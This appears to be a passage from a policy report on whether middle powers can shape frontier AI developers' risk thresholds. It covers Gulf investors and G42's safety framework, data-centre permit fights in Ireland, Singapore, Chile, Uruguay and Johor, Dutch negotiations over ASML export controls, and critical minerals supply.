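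Informal influence is more plausible. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek Gulf investment despite his misgivings. He wanted the investors to have a purely financial role, but worried that the hope of further money could give them soft power over the company. A fund without a vote might influence a developer in this way, especially one that was short of cash and had few other investors.

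There is little reason to expect a fund to use such power in favour of stricter thresholds. A shareholder loses money when the company delays a product, and a host with new data centres to fill also loses rent. If the Gulf states ever pressed a developer about its thresholds, they might easily press for looser ones.

### G42's own framework

G42 also develops models and has written thresholds for them. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, were among the 16 companies that promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish a frontier safety framework. G42 published its framework in February 2025.

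G42's framework resembles the American ones. G42 drew on existing frameworks and outside safety researchers to write it. The first version covered two kinds of dangerous capability, biological threats and cyberattacks. It set no threshold for AI that automates AI research, although the three leading American developers all have one. When a model reaches a threshold, G42 must apply a matching level of safeguards on its use and security against theft. It must restrict the model's release if it cannot provide the safeguards, and pause further development if it cannot provide the security. An internal board oversees this process.

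An Emirati company sets thresholds in the sense that it chose their wording and can change it, but it adopted the method and most of the categories from developers and researchers abroad. Its models are also well behind the frontier, so its thresholds have little effect on the most dangerous systems.

G42 could have used the framework to set conditions for tenants in its data centres. It might have asked each tenant to show that its own thresholds were at least as strict as the framework's, or to hand over test results before running a new model in Abu Dhabi. The published terms for Stargate UAE include neither condition. Providing test results would take OpenAI little extra work, since it already prepares a report for the EU's AI Office, and such results are probably the most a host could realistically get.

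The Emirati government has not filled the gap with law, holding off on strict AI rules for fear of discouraging investors. Both Gulf governments have also proposed "digital embassies", in which a foreign government or company would keep data and systems in the Gulf under its own country's law. CSIS counts this among the region's attractions. Governments that offer developers exemptions from local rules will find it hard to use those rules to influence developers' risk thresholds.

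### Indispensable partners or dependent customers

The Gulf states could have real influence if American towns and power grids cannot accommodate enough data centres, because developers would then need sites abroad, and few other countries can offer both gigawatts of power and the money to build. CSIS expects "asymmetric interdependence", in which the United States relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly while the Gulf relies on American technology. It also notes that China's freely available models and less restricted chips give the Gulf an alternative. The US government has other reasons to keep Gulf rulers content, including their investments in America and the customers they could bring to American technology in Africa and Asia.

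Most of the Gulf states' influence is over Washington and concerns chips. It helped the UAE and Saudi Arabia obtain licences that the Biden administration had been reluctant to grant. To affect a risk threshold, they would have to persuade the American government to order its developers to change it, which is a far larger request than a shipment of chips.

The option of turning to China also gives the UAE less leverage than it seems to. The UAE promised to give up its AI ties with China to get American chips, and returning to Chinese suppliers would put its next licence at risk. It would have to run its new data centres on slower chips while OpenAI carried on elsewhere. The United States also has other possible hosts. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. An administration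 that shared their aim might prefer to send chips to democratic allies.

The dependent-customer view therefore fits the evidence better for now, at least on risk thresholds. It could become less accurate if OpenAI or xAI relied on the Gulf for a fifth or more of its computing, owned the machines there and had no spare capacity at home. That was a long way off in late 2026. Neither government is known to have asked a developer to change a threshold, so it is unclear how a developer would respond.

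By late 2026, the Gulf states had changed only one of the five objects of bargaining, deployment terms, through agreements that settled where OpenAI would host some of its work and who could use the machines. They had not changed access to models, disclosure, the procedure for setting thresholds or the thresholds themselves.

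## Permits, grid connections and water as conditions on data centres

The Gulf states sought data centres, but other hosts have been more willing to refuse them. Ireland, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and the Malaysian state of Johor have turned projects away or made companies redesign them. Their demands concerned electricity, water and land. In principle, a government could also use data centre permits to control which AI models a company trains on its territory. But it would struggle to defend such a condition in court, check that the company was complying and stop the work from moving elsewhere.

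### The three consents

A large data centre usually needs planning permission, a connection to the electricity grid, and either a water supply or approval for a cooling system that affects local water. Different authorities often grant these.

Local governments normally grant planning permission. In Ireland, a county council decides first, and a national body, An Coimisiún Pleanála, hears appeals. Johor puts each application through five levels of vetting, and the local council gives the final approval, according to w.media's *Johor stops approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers*.

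Grid operators decide on connections under rules set by an energy regulator. Ireland's two operators, EirGrid and ESB Networks, follow directions from the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). The Irish parliament's website, Oireachtas (2024), describes the CRU as independent and accountable to a parliamentary committee, so a minister cannot simply tell it how to treat an application.

Arrangements for water vary more. Johor's state government allocates treated water to each data centre. Chile and Uruguay considered water as part of an environmental permit. Uruguay's environment ministry grants its permits in stages, first for the location and then for construction.

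### Ireland and Singapore ration electricity

Data centres used 5 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024, according to the CRU. Before the limits began, EirGrid had agreed to connect data centres likely to need 1,800 megawatts (MW) and had applications for another 2,000 MW, according to *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development* in The Irish Times.

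In November 2021 the CRU told the grid operators to consider whether a proposed data centre was in an area where the network was already strained, but it declined to impose an explicit moratorium. EirGrid nevertheless began telling companies just before Christmas that it would connect no new centres around Dublin until at least 2028, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*. RTÉ reported that EirGrid had issued seven warnings about electricity supply within 12 months, and that it let projects already in the pipeline go ahead.

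The CRU replaced these rules in December 2025. A new data centre must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, equal to the most power it could draw from the grid. This generation must take part in the wholesale market. The company must also match at least 80 percent of its annual demand with new renewable power generated in the Republic, and has six years to get those projects running.

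On-site power can move the strain from the electricity grid to the gas network. The CRU calculated that 17 planned centres would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes (The Irish Times, *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas*, 2026). Three environmental groups are challenging the policy in the High Court because it lets data centres rely on fossil fuels (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026).

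The American company Avaio Digital chose a site in Mayo, on the west coast, in response to the limits around Dublin. In September 2026 it lost its planning permission on climate grounds, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026). It then dropped the €1.5 billion project and decided to leave Ireland. Its Irish subsidiary had lost only $1.2 million trying to get the project to construction, according to The Irish Times' *US data centre developer to exit Ireland after dropping €1.5bn Mayo project* (2026). This fits the theory of the obsolescing bargain, which predicts that a company can leave cheaply before it has built anything.

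Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the land, water and energy they used, then resumed in small steps. It awarded 80 MW in 2023 (Caillavet, 2025, *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres*). In August 2026 it provisionally awarded 50 MW each to four operators, chosen from more than 20 proposals. According to *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (EDB, 2026), a fact sheet from the government's economic development board, the winners promised to get more than half their power from green sources, use liquid cooling and build on Jurong Island, where the government is developing a low-carbon site.

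While Singapore paused new data centres, much of the investment went to neighbouring Malaysia. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) puts Johor's gain from the pause at US$35 billion. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from the regional economic research office AMRO, also credits the pause with boosting investment there.

### Chile and Uruguay change Google's cooling

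In early 2020 Google got permission to build a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. Chile had been in drought for about a decade, and residents and local officials objected to how much water the centre would use. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit, according to The Star's *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024). The court told Google to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer under central Santiago and suggested that the company might have to change the cooling system, Latin Times reported.

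That September, Google abandoned its plan and said it would start again with an air-cooled centre at the same location, according to bne IntelliNews' *Google scraps $200mn Chile data centre plan over environmental concerns* (2024). The ruling may not be the only reason for the change, because Google had already offered to switch to air cooling, according to Semafor's *Chile Google data center gets permit partially revoked*.

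Google's first plan for a data centre in Uruguay, announced in 2020, would have used up to 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google's Uruguay data center approved after reformulation*. By 2023 Uruguay was in a severe drought. That year Google proposed one building instead of two, with air cooling and a third of the original capacity. Nearshore Americas reported that the environment ministry approved the new plan on condition that Google did not delay construction by more than two years.

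Accounts differ on how firmly the ministry had acted. The environment minister said Google had withdrawn the first plan, according to BNamericas' *Google reportedly reformulating Uruguay datacenter plans*, but BNamericas' *Google starts construction of US$850mn Uruguay datacenter* says the ministry refused it a licence. Either way, Google stayed in Uruguay and is building the centre. It will use less than 560 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, according to Developing Telecoms' *Google gets go-ahead for Uruguay data centre after water worries*. That averages less than 64 MW, which is small by the standards of frontier AI.

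### Johor screens its boom

In June 2024, Johor set up a committee to vet data centres. Over five months it refused four of 14 applications, some because the companies had chosen sites without adequate utilities, according to Malay Mail (2024).

In November 2025 Johor stopped approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centres, which have more basic infrastructure. (These tiers are unrelated to the systemic risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice.) The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025) reports that such centres can use up to 50 million litres of water a day. Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026) reports that, a year later, Johor's chief minister said 19 centres had applied for 73 million litres of treated water a day and the state had approved 21 million. That is an average of about 1.1 million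 litres a day for each centre.

Operators in Johor adapted their water and power supplies. AsiaOne reports that China's ZDATA uses only treated wastewater at its centre there, that Japan's NTT will recirculate its cooling water, and that Bridge Data Centres gets more than half its power in Johor from solar energy. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that tighter scrutiny could send investment to Thailand, but also that Johor remained one of the most stable places to build. The consultancy JLL still expects Johor's data centre capacity to grow eightfold, to 7,000 MW.

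| Host | Main demand | What companies changed | Did they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | No new load on Dublin's grid, later new generation | Location and power source | Avaio did |
| Singapore | Limited capacity and greener power | Power source, cooling and site | Much new investment went to Johor |
| Chile | Protection of an aquifer | Cooling | Google kept the site |
| Uruguay | Less use of drinking water | Cooling and size | Google stayed |
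| Johor | Less treated water and suitable locations | Water source, cooling and power | Few signs of it so far |

Companies mostly stayed when they could meet the host's demand by redesigning the building, but went elsewhere when the host had no capacity to give them or refused permission altogether.

### Why the demands concerned local harm

The authorities that grant these consents have legal powers for particular purposes. In the Irish court case, the CRU's lawyers argued that its primary role was to protect the security of electricity supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). A regulator that has to defend the weight it gave the climate would find a condition about biological weapons much harder to justify.

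English courts have dealt with this problem in planning law. A council had allowed a company to use old aircraft hangars near Newbury as warehouses, on condition that it later demolish them. In 1980 the House of Lords held that a condition must serve a planning purpose and fairly relate to the development, and that this one did not relate closely enough to using the hangars for storage.

A limit on AI training may be open to legal challenge even if the company volunteers it. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of permission for a wind turbine because the council, in granting it, had given weight to a promise to share revenue with the local community. A host government could argue that a limit on training is more closely tied to a data centre than the revenue promise was to the turbine, because training is what the building is for. But a dangerous model could do harm anywhere,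 so a court might still question what the condition had to do with that site.

Planning departments are also unlikely to employ anyone who can judge how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, since even the EU's AI Office has trouble recruiting such people. Department engineers can work out how much water a cooling system needs, and the files for Google's centre in Uruguay cover matters such as nitrogen dioxide from its 27 diesel generators, according to the Pulitzer Center.

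Local politics has the same effect. People near a data centre notice a water shortage or a higher electricity bill, but they have no more reason than anyone else to worry about a model trained there. The novelist Sally Rooney, who lives in Mayo, did object to Avaio's project partly over its use, because she thought much of the work done in data centres was pointless advertising, but the project lost its permission on climate grounds.

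Some hosts have asked for local benefits as well as protection from harm. Singapore favoured operators that offered research partnerships with local organisations, and AsiaOne reports that the Malaysian state of Selangor wants 30 percent local content in areas such as chip design and cooling. None of these demands concerned the risk of a model.

### A permit that limits training

Suppose a state grants a permit for a 50 MW data centre, the size of each award in Singapore, on the condition that the operator does not let anyone train a model there that could significantly help a non-expert make a biological weapon. The operator rents the building to a cloud company, which rents the chips to a frontier developer.

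The state would struggle to detect a breach. An electricity meter might show that a large training run was under way, because thousands of chips start and stop together, but it could not show what the model was able to do. The developer might not know either until it tested the model, and by then the training that broke the rule would have happened.

The state could limit the amount of computing instead, since that is easier to measure. It might borrow the figure of 10^25 operations from the EU's AI Act. At the density expected in Abu Dhabi's first buildings, 50 MW would power the equivalent of about 63,000 H100 chips. If each managed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the site would reach the limit in

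10^25 ÷ (63,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 400,000 seconds,

or less than five days. A limit that low would stop nearly all large training runs, including harmless ones. A much higher limit would let more dangerous models through, and a developer could stay under it by spreading a run across several sites. To enforce the original condition, the state would need the developer's test results and someone qualified to check them.

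The permit would also bind the data centre's operator rather than the AI developer, and the operator may have no right to see what its customers' customers are doing. The operator could put the condition in its lease and require the cloud company to pass it on to the developer. If the developer broke it, the state could punish the operator, which could then sue or evict the cloud company. This would take time, and the operator would have good reason not to check closely. The condition would work better on a company like Google, which builds its own data centres and develops frontier models. Google's sites in Chile and Uruguay therefore come closest to giving a host state direct power over a developer.

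Even so, the developer could easily comply without changing its threshold. Training doesn't need to happen near a model's users, so the developer could train the model in another country and copy it to the 50 MW site to serve customers. The state would then be hosting the model it had worried about. If the state also banned the use of such models, the developer could serve the same customers from across the border.

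A more ambitious state might threaten to close the site unless the developer delayed its new model worldwide. If the developer in the earlier bargaining example were the size of OpenAI, a 50 MW site would be about 0.9 percent of its estimated 5.7 GW. Assuming revenue fell in proportion, losing the site would cost it about 0.9 of the 100 units it earned each quarter. These losses would take more than eight years to add up to the 30-unit cost of the delay.

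### What a shortage of grid capacity could win

The best argument for this lever is that developers cannot easily find another site with power. Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* reports that new data centres in the EU can wait two to ten years for a grid connection, and seven to ten in hubs such as Dublin, Frankfurt and London. The magazine credits these figures only to "international estimates", so they are rough. JLL estimates that 57 percent of data centre projects worldwide were delayed by at least three months in 2025, for reasons including grid connections, equipment and residents' objections.

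A site is worth more to the developer during a shortage. If the developer could not replace the 50 MW for seven years, it would lose about 25 units in the example, close to the 30 units lost to the delay. Over ten years it would lose about 35. But the ten-year figure assumes that the developer cannot add computing anywhere in the world for a decade, and Johor's growth during Singapore's pause suggests that capacity can grow quickly in a neighbouring country.

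A state's threat to refuse a data centre would be believable because, unlike closing a market to a developer, refusal saves the state electricity and may please local residents. Ireland and Singapore each restricted new data centres for years. Their experience suggests that a host can carry out such a threat, but that doing so does little harm to a frontier developer.

The host could therefore use a shortage to win a small concession from the developer. In the example, the developer lost 2 units by providing a confidential safety report, so a credible threat to withhold the site for about seven months would be enough to obtain one. Several hosts acting together, or a hub that applied one rule to every site, could ask for more. Johor's planned 7,000 MW is more than OpenAI's estimated total, although many American and Chinese companies will share it and much of it will be used for ordinary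 cloud work.

Singapore has the most suitable procedure for trying to attach AI safety conditions to data centre approvals. Applicants compete for approval, and the criteria already include strengthening the country's reputation as a trusted AI hub. The four winners in the latest round all offered more than the minimum on sustainability. Singapore plans to consider another round in 18 to 24 months, and it could then favour operators whose tenants agree to share safety test results for any frontier model they train there. An open competition with published strategic criteria would probably be easier to defend than an unexpected condition in a planning permit.

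The opportunity may not last. Ireland has reopened a route to the grid, and Britain is changing its connection rules. CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026) says the British government and its energy regulator have powers until December 2028 to speed up these changes. Governments are also under pressure to approve more centres. In October 2026 an Irish lobbyist said the "stroke of a pen" could solve the industry's problems, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026).

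These hosts changed only one of the five objects of bargaining, deployment terms, by influencing where companies put their data centres and how they power and cool them. They did not change access to models, disclosure, the procedure for setting thresholds or the level of the thresholds.

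## ASML and the Dutch negotiations over chip-making machines

A developer that loses a data centre site in one country can look for another, but its chipmakers can buy the machines that print the most advanced chips only from ASML, a company in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. If supplying something indispensable were enough to give a middle power a say over frontier AI, the Netherlands should have one. Its negotiations with the United States from 2022 to 2024 over ASML's sales to China are the best evidence of how much leverage such a position gives.

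### What the machines do and why only ASML makes them

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive material. The chipmaker washes away the parts of the coating that the light has softened, etches the exposed surface with a corrosive chemical, and repeats the process for each layer of the chip. Smaller circuits need light of a shorter wavelength.

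ASML sells two main types of chip-making machine. Its deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and can make chips down to what the industry calls the 7-nanometre generation. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and make later generations, including the processors that train frontier models. Nikon of Japan also makes DUV immersion machines, but only ASML makes EUV machines.

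EUV light is hard to produce and control. A laser creates it by hitting tiny droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heating them to 220,000°C. Air and glass absorb the light, so mirrors must guide it through a vacuum, and only the German company Zeiss can make those mirrors. According to *Challenges to Chokepoints* (Dylan, 2026), developing EUV cost an estimated tens of billions of dollars, and ASML now makes about 70 EUV machines a year.

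ASML owes its monopoly partly to American decisions. After Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue it. ASML joined through a merger in 1999 and received a licence to make the machines, while tensions with Japan kept out Nikon and Canon. Two years later ASML bought the leading American lithography company and became the only company with access to the American patents. A newcomer would also have to match the practical skill of ASML's engineers, who work alongside the machines in customers' factories. Canon has spent years on a different method that stamps patterns onto the wafer, but the stamps wear out.

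### The negotiations over China

American officials began lobbying the Dutch in 2018 to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, according to Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*. The Dutch stopped licensing EUV exports to China in 2019. The later dispute was over DUV immersion machines, which Chinese chipmakers could still buy.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of 11 types of American chip-making equipment. Acting alone was a gamble. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace this equipment by itself, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Washington therefore wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their companies from filling the gap and to restrict sales of their own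 lithography machines. By hurting American companies first, it could show its allies that it was willing to make the sacrifice it was asking of them.

President Biden raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and later that month the United States reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan. None of the three governments published it, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely.

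In June 2023 the Dutch introduced a licence requirement for the best DUV immersion machines, defined as those that can line up one layer of a circuit with the layer below to within 1.50 nanometres. The rule covered three ASML models.

China's share of ASML's sales still rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. In September 2023 the Dutch government gave ASML licences to keep shipping until January 2024, and the company reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. The US government complained, and in January 2024 the Dutch government revoked the licences for two of the three models.

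The United States had meanwhile gone further on its own. In October 2023 it began requiring American licences for less accurate ASML machines, with an error between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres, if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. The Dutch regained the right to decide on these exports by adopting the American policy. They began requiring their own licences for the same machines in September 2024, and the American requirement then lapsed.

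### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

Export controls normally apply to goods leaving the country that makes the rules. American law also covers foreign goods in two ways, one of which depends on their American parts. If these parts make up more than a certain share of a product's value, usually a quarter for goods going to China, the exporter needs an American licence. In October 2023 Washington cut that share to zero for the less accurate ASML machines, so a single American part was enough to require a licence.

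The other way is the foreign direct product rule, which applies if the maker used American technology or software. Washington used it in December 2024 to cover ASML machines re-exported from third countries.

ASML would find it very hard to build a machine that these rules don't cover. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, and another American subsidiary makes the tools that detect defects in wafers. The US Department of Energy granted the original EUV licence. The machines also run on chips that American companies designed with American software. ASML's customers are mostly outside Europe too. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) reports that Europe provided less than 1 percent of the company's revenue in 2025.

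American law has a limit, however. It lets Washington forbid ASML to sell a machine, but it cannot force ASML to sell one.

### What the negotiators remembered

Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, spent a few weeks researching the talks and interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials who took part. The interviews supported the view that without American pressure, the Dutch would not have restricted DUV machines when they did.

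Dylan also asked why Washington had not used the foreign direct product rule sooner. Former American officials said using it would have been easy, and one called the rule a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration wanted allies to cooperate willingly. Some also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to remove American parts. None of the officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

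The study previews a longer paper and does not give the number of people Dylan interviewed. The former officials may prefer to remember their restraint as loyalty to allies rather than caution. They were also describing a single negotiation, under a president who valued alliances more than his successor does.

Dylan's test of leverage is also fairly narrow. A government can need another's cooperation, and make concessions to get it, without fearing retaliation. CSIS's account suggests that Washington needed the Dutch, because its controls would have failed if ASML and other Dutch companies had helped China replace American equipment. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, said publicly in October 2022 that allies had wanted the United States to have "skin in the game", and called the new controls a "down payment".

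Dylan answers that Washington would not have adopted the controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, and that the apparent Dutch delay in 2023 followed a timetable both sides had agreed on. The timetable may itself have been a concession, since ASML sold many machines in the meantime. The Dutch probably gained some time and got American companies to bear some of the losses too, but they still adopted the controls Washington wanted.

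### A second test in Congress

The Netherlands is now in a similar dispute with a less accommodating Washington. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on chip-making equipment for China. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that if they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines. In early December, Congress was trying to attach the MATCH Act to its annual defence bill. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that the restrictions could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent.

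The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. This could do more damage than a ban on sales. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that without maintenance the share of working chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

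The Dutch have relied mostly on persuasion. In June they joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains. According to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the cabinet hoped to appear a reliable partner and so convince Congress that the existing restrictions were enough.

The Dutch have since hardened their tone. In November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Parliament then wrote to American lawmakers, and on 4 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

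According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Reuters reported that the Dutch government would consider countermeasures with the EU if the bill became law (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). The report did not mention withholding EUV machines. Even with the country's most valuable listed company at risk, the government has so far behaved much as Dylan's study suggests it would.

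### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage over a leading power only if it meets three conditions:

- It controls an asset that the leading power cannot easily replace.
- Losing the asset would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
- It can withstand the leading power's escalation for long enough to matter.

ASML's machines clearly meet the condition on substitutes, but the balance of costs is less favourable. At the rate of its record third quarter of 2026, halting all exports would cost ASML €11.7 billion in sales every three months, though it might recover some of them later. The United States could lose more in total, but its economy is many times larger. Withstanding escalation would be the hardest condition for the Netherlands to meet, because Washington could cut off the supply of the machines' light source or retaliate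 through finance and military protection. The probability that the Dutch would carry out a threat to halt exports looks close to zero, so under the earlier bargaining test the size of the American loss hardly matters.

Taiwan has an even more valuable asset in TSMC, which makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. TSMC's new factories in Arizona will reduce American dependence on the island, but only slowly. Taiwan's weakness is that it relies on American support against China, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) notes that TSMC faces the risk of instability between the two. Taiwan publicly agreed to support enforcement of the foreign direct product rule before the Dutch and Japanese had made their deal.

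South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that every new AI chip needs. A halt in memory exports would affect developers sooner than a halt in ASML's deliveries, because a factory can keep using the lithography machines it already has. But the American company Micron also makes this memory, and Washington could retaliate by withholding the permission that the Korean companies need to equip their factories in China. It first granted that permission for one year in October 2022, made it open-ended in 2023 and moved to revoke it in 2025.

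Japan supplies many of the ultra-pure chemicals and precisely made materials that chip factories use. Factories consume these constantly, so a halt in exports would hurt them once their stocks ran down, but the factories may find substitutes. When Japan tightened exports of three chip materials to South Korea in 2019, Korean companies turned to other suppliers and expanded production at home. Japan also depends on American forces for its defence, and its toolmakers Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron would face the same pressure from the MATCH Act as ASML would.

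### Whether a crisis over AI safety would be different

The talks over China may be a poor guide to what the Dutch could achieve in an emergency. Washington was asking them to give up some sales, and their own view of China was hardening, so they would have been foolish to risk ASML's whole business over those sales. A government that believed an American developer was about to release a catastrophically dangerous model might accept much larger losses.

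The Dutch may also become less willing to defer to Washington. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that they accepted billions of dollars in lost sales because they assumed the United States was a reliable partner, and that erratic American trade policy is weakening that assumption.

In the dispute over China, Washington could block sales that the Dutch wanted to allow, but American export law could not make ASML deliver machines that the Dutch withheld in a safety crisis. If Washington retaliated by cutting off the supply of EUV light sources, ASML could not build any EUV machines, and chip production would slow just as the Dutch had threatened. Washington would have to use other pressure, such as tariffs or a threat to withdraw military support.

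The Dutch might also act with other suppliers, which could reduce the number of substitutes and spread any retaliation among them. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel argue that American dependence on Dutch consent gives Europe leverage. Casteels replies that export control is a national power under EU law, so the United States can deal with one government at a time.

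In one respect, though, the talks over China were easier for the Dutch, because they could have got their way by refusing a request. In a safety crisis, they would have to make Washington order its developers to change a threshold, and keep up the threat until it did. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) recommends that governments keep assets like ASML as a deterrent within alliances rather than use them routinely. The Netherlands might, for example, use ASML to discourage Washington from cutting off Dutch access to AI models. That threat would be more believable, since the Dutch would have to act only if Washington harmed them first.

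Dylan's study is therefore fairly good evidence that ASML gives the Dutch little leverage in an ordinary trade dispute, but much weaker evidence that the same is true in an emergency.

### What a halt in deliveries would do

If the Dutch stopped exporting EUV machines, they would slow AI development before they affected any risk threshold. Even the slowdown would take time, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they had. Suppose chipmakers had 350 EUV machines, an invented figure, and expected 70 more each year. After a one-year halt they would have 350 instead of 420, or 17 percent fewer than planned, and after two years they would have 29 percent fewer. They could protect the supply of AI chips for a while by making fewer chips for phones. Ending servicing would probably have a faster effect, but it would also do more harm to everyone else who needs chips.

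Other middle powers would suffer before the developers did. ASML's largest customer is TSMC, so Taiwan would be among the first to lose business. OpenAI and Anthropic would notice later, when new processors became scarcer or more expensive, and they would still have the chips already in their data centres.

A chip shortage could delay when a model reaches a threshold without changing the threshold. A developer that required stronger safeguards at 60 points on a biology test would still require them at 60, but its models would reach that score later. The extra months could be valuable if the developer spent them improving its safeguards. But to get the threshold lowered to 50, the Dutch would have to offer to resume machine deliveries in exchange, and the US government would have to impose the lower threshold on its developers.

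The negotiations of 2022 to 2024 settled which machines Chinese chipmakers could buy. They did not change any of the five things states bargain over with frontier AI developers: access to models, deployment terms, disclosure, the procedure for setting risk thresholds and the level of those thresholds.

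## Critical minerals, helium and energy exports

A chipmaker can use an ASML machine for years after buying it, but chipmaking requires a constant supply of gases and metals. Some of the countries that supply them are poor and have little else that an AI developer needs. China, which refines most of the important metals, has shown how much a dominant supplier can win from Washington.

### What AI needs and who supplies it

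| Material | Main uses in AI | Leading producer | Leading refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power and communications chips | A by-product of refining other metals | China, 99% |
| Germanium | Optical fibre for data networks | A by-product of zinc and coal | China, share uncertain |
| Rare earths | Magnets in fans and hard drives | China, about 70% | China, about 90% |
| Copper | Cables, transformers and chip wiring | Chile, nearly a quarter | China, over 40% |
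| Cobalt | Backup batteries | Democratic Republic of the Congo, 73% | China, about 80% |
| Helium | Cooling silicon wafers during manufacture | United States, 43%; Qatar, 33% | Usually purified near the gas field |

The gallium, cobalt mining and helium figures are for 2025 and come from the US Geological Survey summaries *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), *Cobalt* (Ewing, 2026) and *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026). The cobalt refining share is a 2023 estimate from IISD's *Commodity Profile Cobalt* (2026). Most germanium producers do not publish their output, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026).

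Gallium is the clearest example of why refining gives a country more power than mining. Refineries that process bauxite, the ore of aluminium, can extract gallium as a by-product. Bauxite contains about 50 parts per million of gallium, so the 19,000 kg that American manufacturers use each year would require at least 380,000 tonnes of ore, and the world mines hundreds of millions of tonnes a year. Other countries have plenty of bauxite but almost no working plants that recover the gallium.

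Middle powers used to have more leverage through gallium. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016. Chinese plants made about 900,000 kg in 2025 and could make 1.6 million kg a year, so they could push down the price if a newcomer tried to compete. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) found that China's shares of mineral reserves were much smaller than its shares of production.

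A country that mines ore but doesn't refine it has to sell to refiners, who can buy from several mines. Importers can't always avoid a refining country by buying from a third country. For example, the rare earths that the United States imports from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia come partly from Chinese material, according to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026).

### What China obtained with its export licences

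China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024. It extended the licence requirement to some rare earths in April 2025.

In May 2025, Washington retaliated against China's restrictions on rare earth exports by cutting off sales of chip-design software to China. KTVZ reported that China then agreed to approve rare earth exports and the United States agreed to allow exports of the software, ethane and jet engines again. The Spokesman-Review reported that Beijing had to speed up its approvals first.

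In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, some of which would have applied to goods made abroad. It suspended them for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met. In return, the United States paused a new rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*. The United States also suspended measures against Chinese shipping, EY (2025) reported, and dropped a threatened 100 percent tariff, according to the South China Morning Post.

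Much of this only reversed recent American actions. The software ban and the 100 percent tariff were responses to Chinese controls. The pause in the ownership rule was a bigger gain, because it weakened American export controls that predated China's October announcement.

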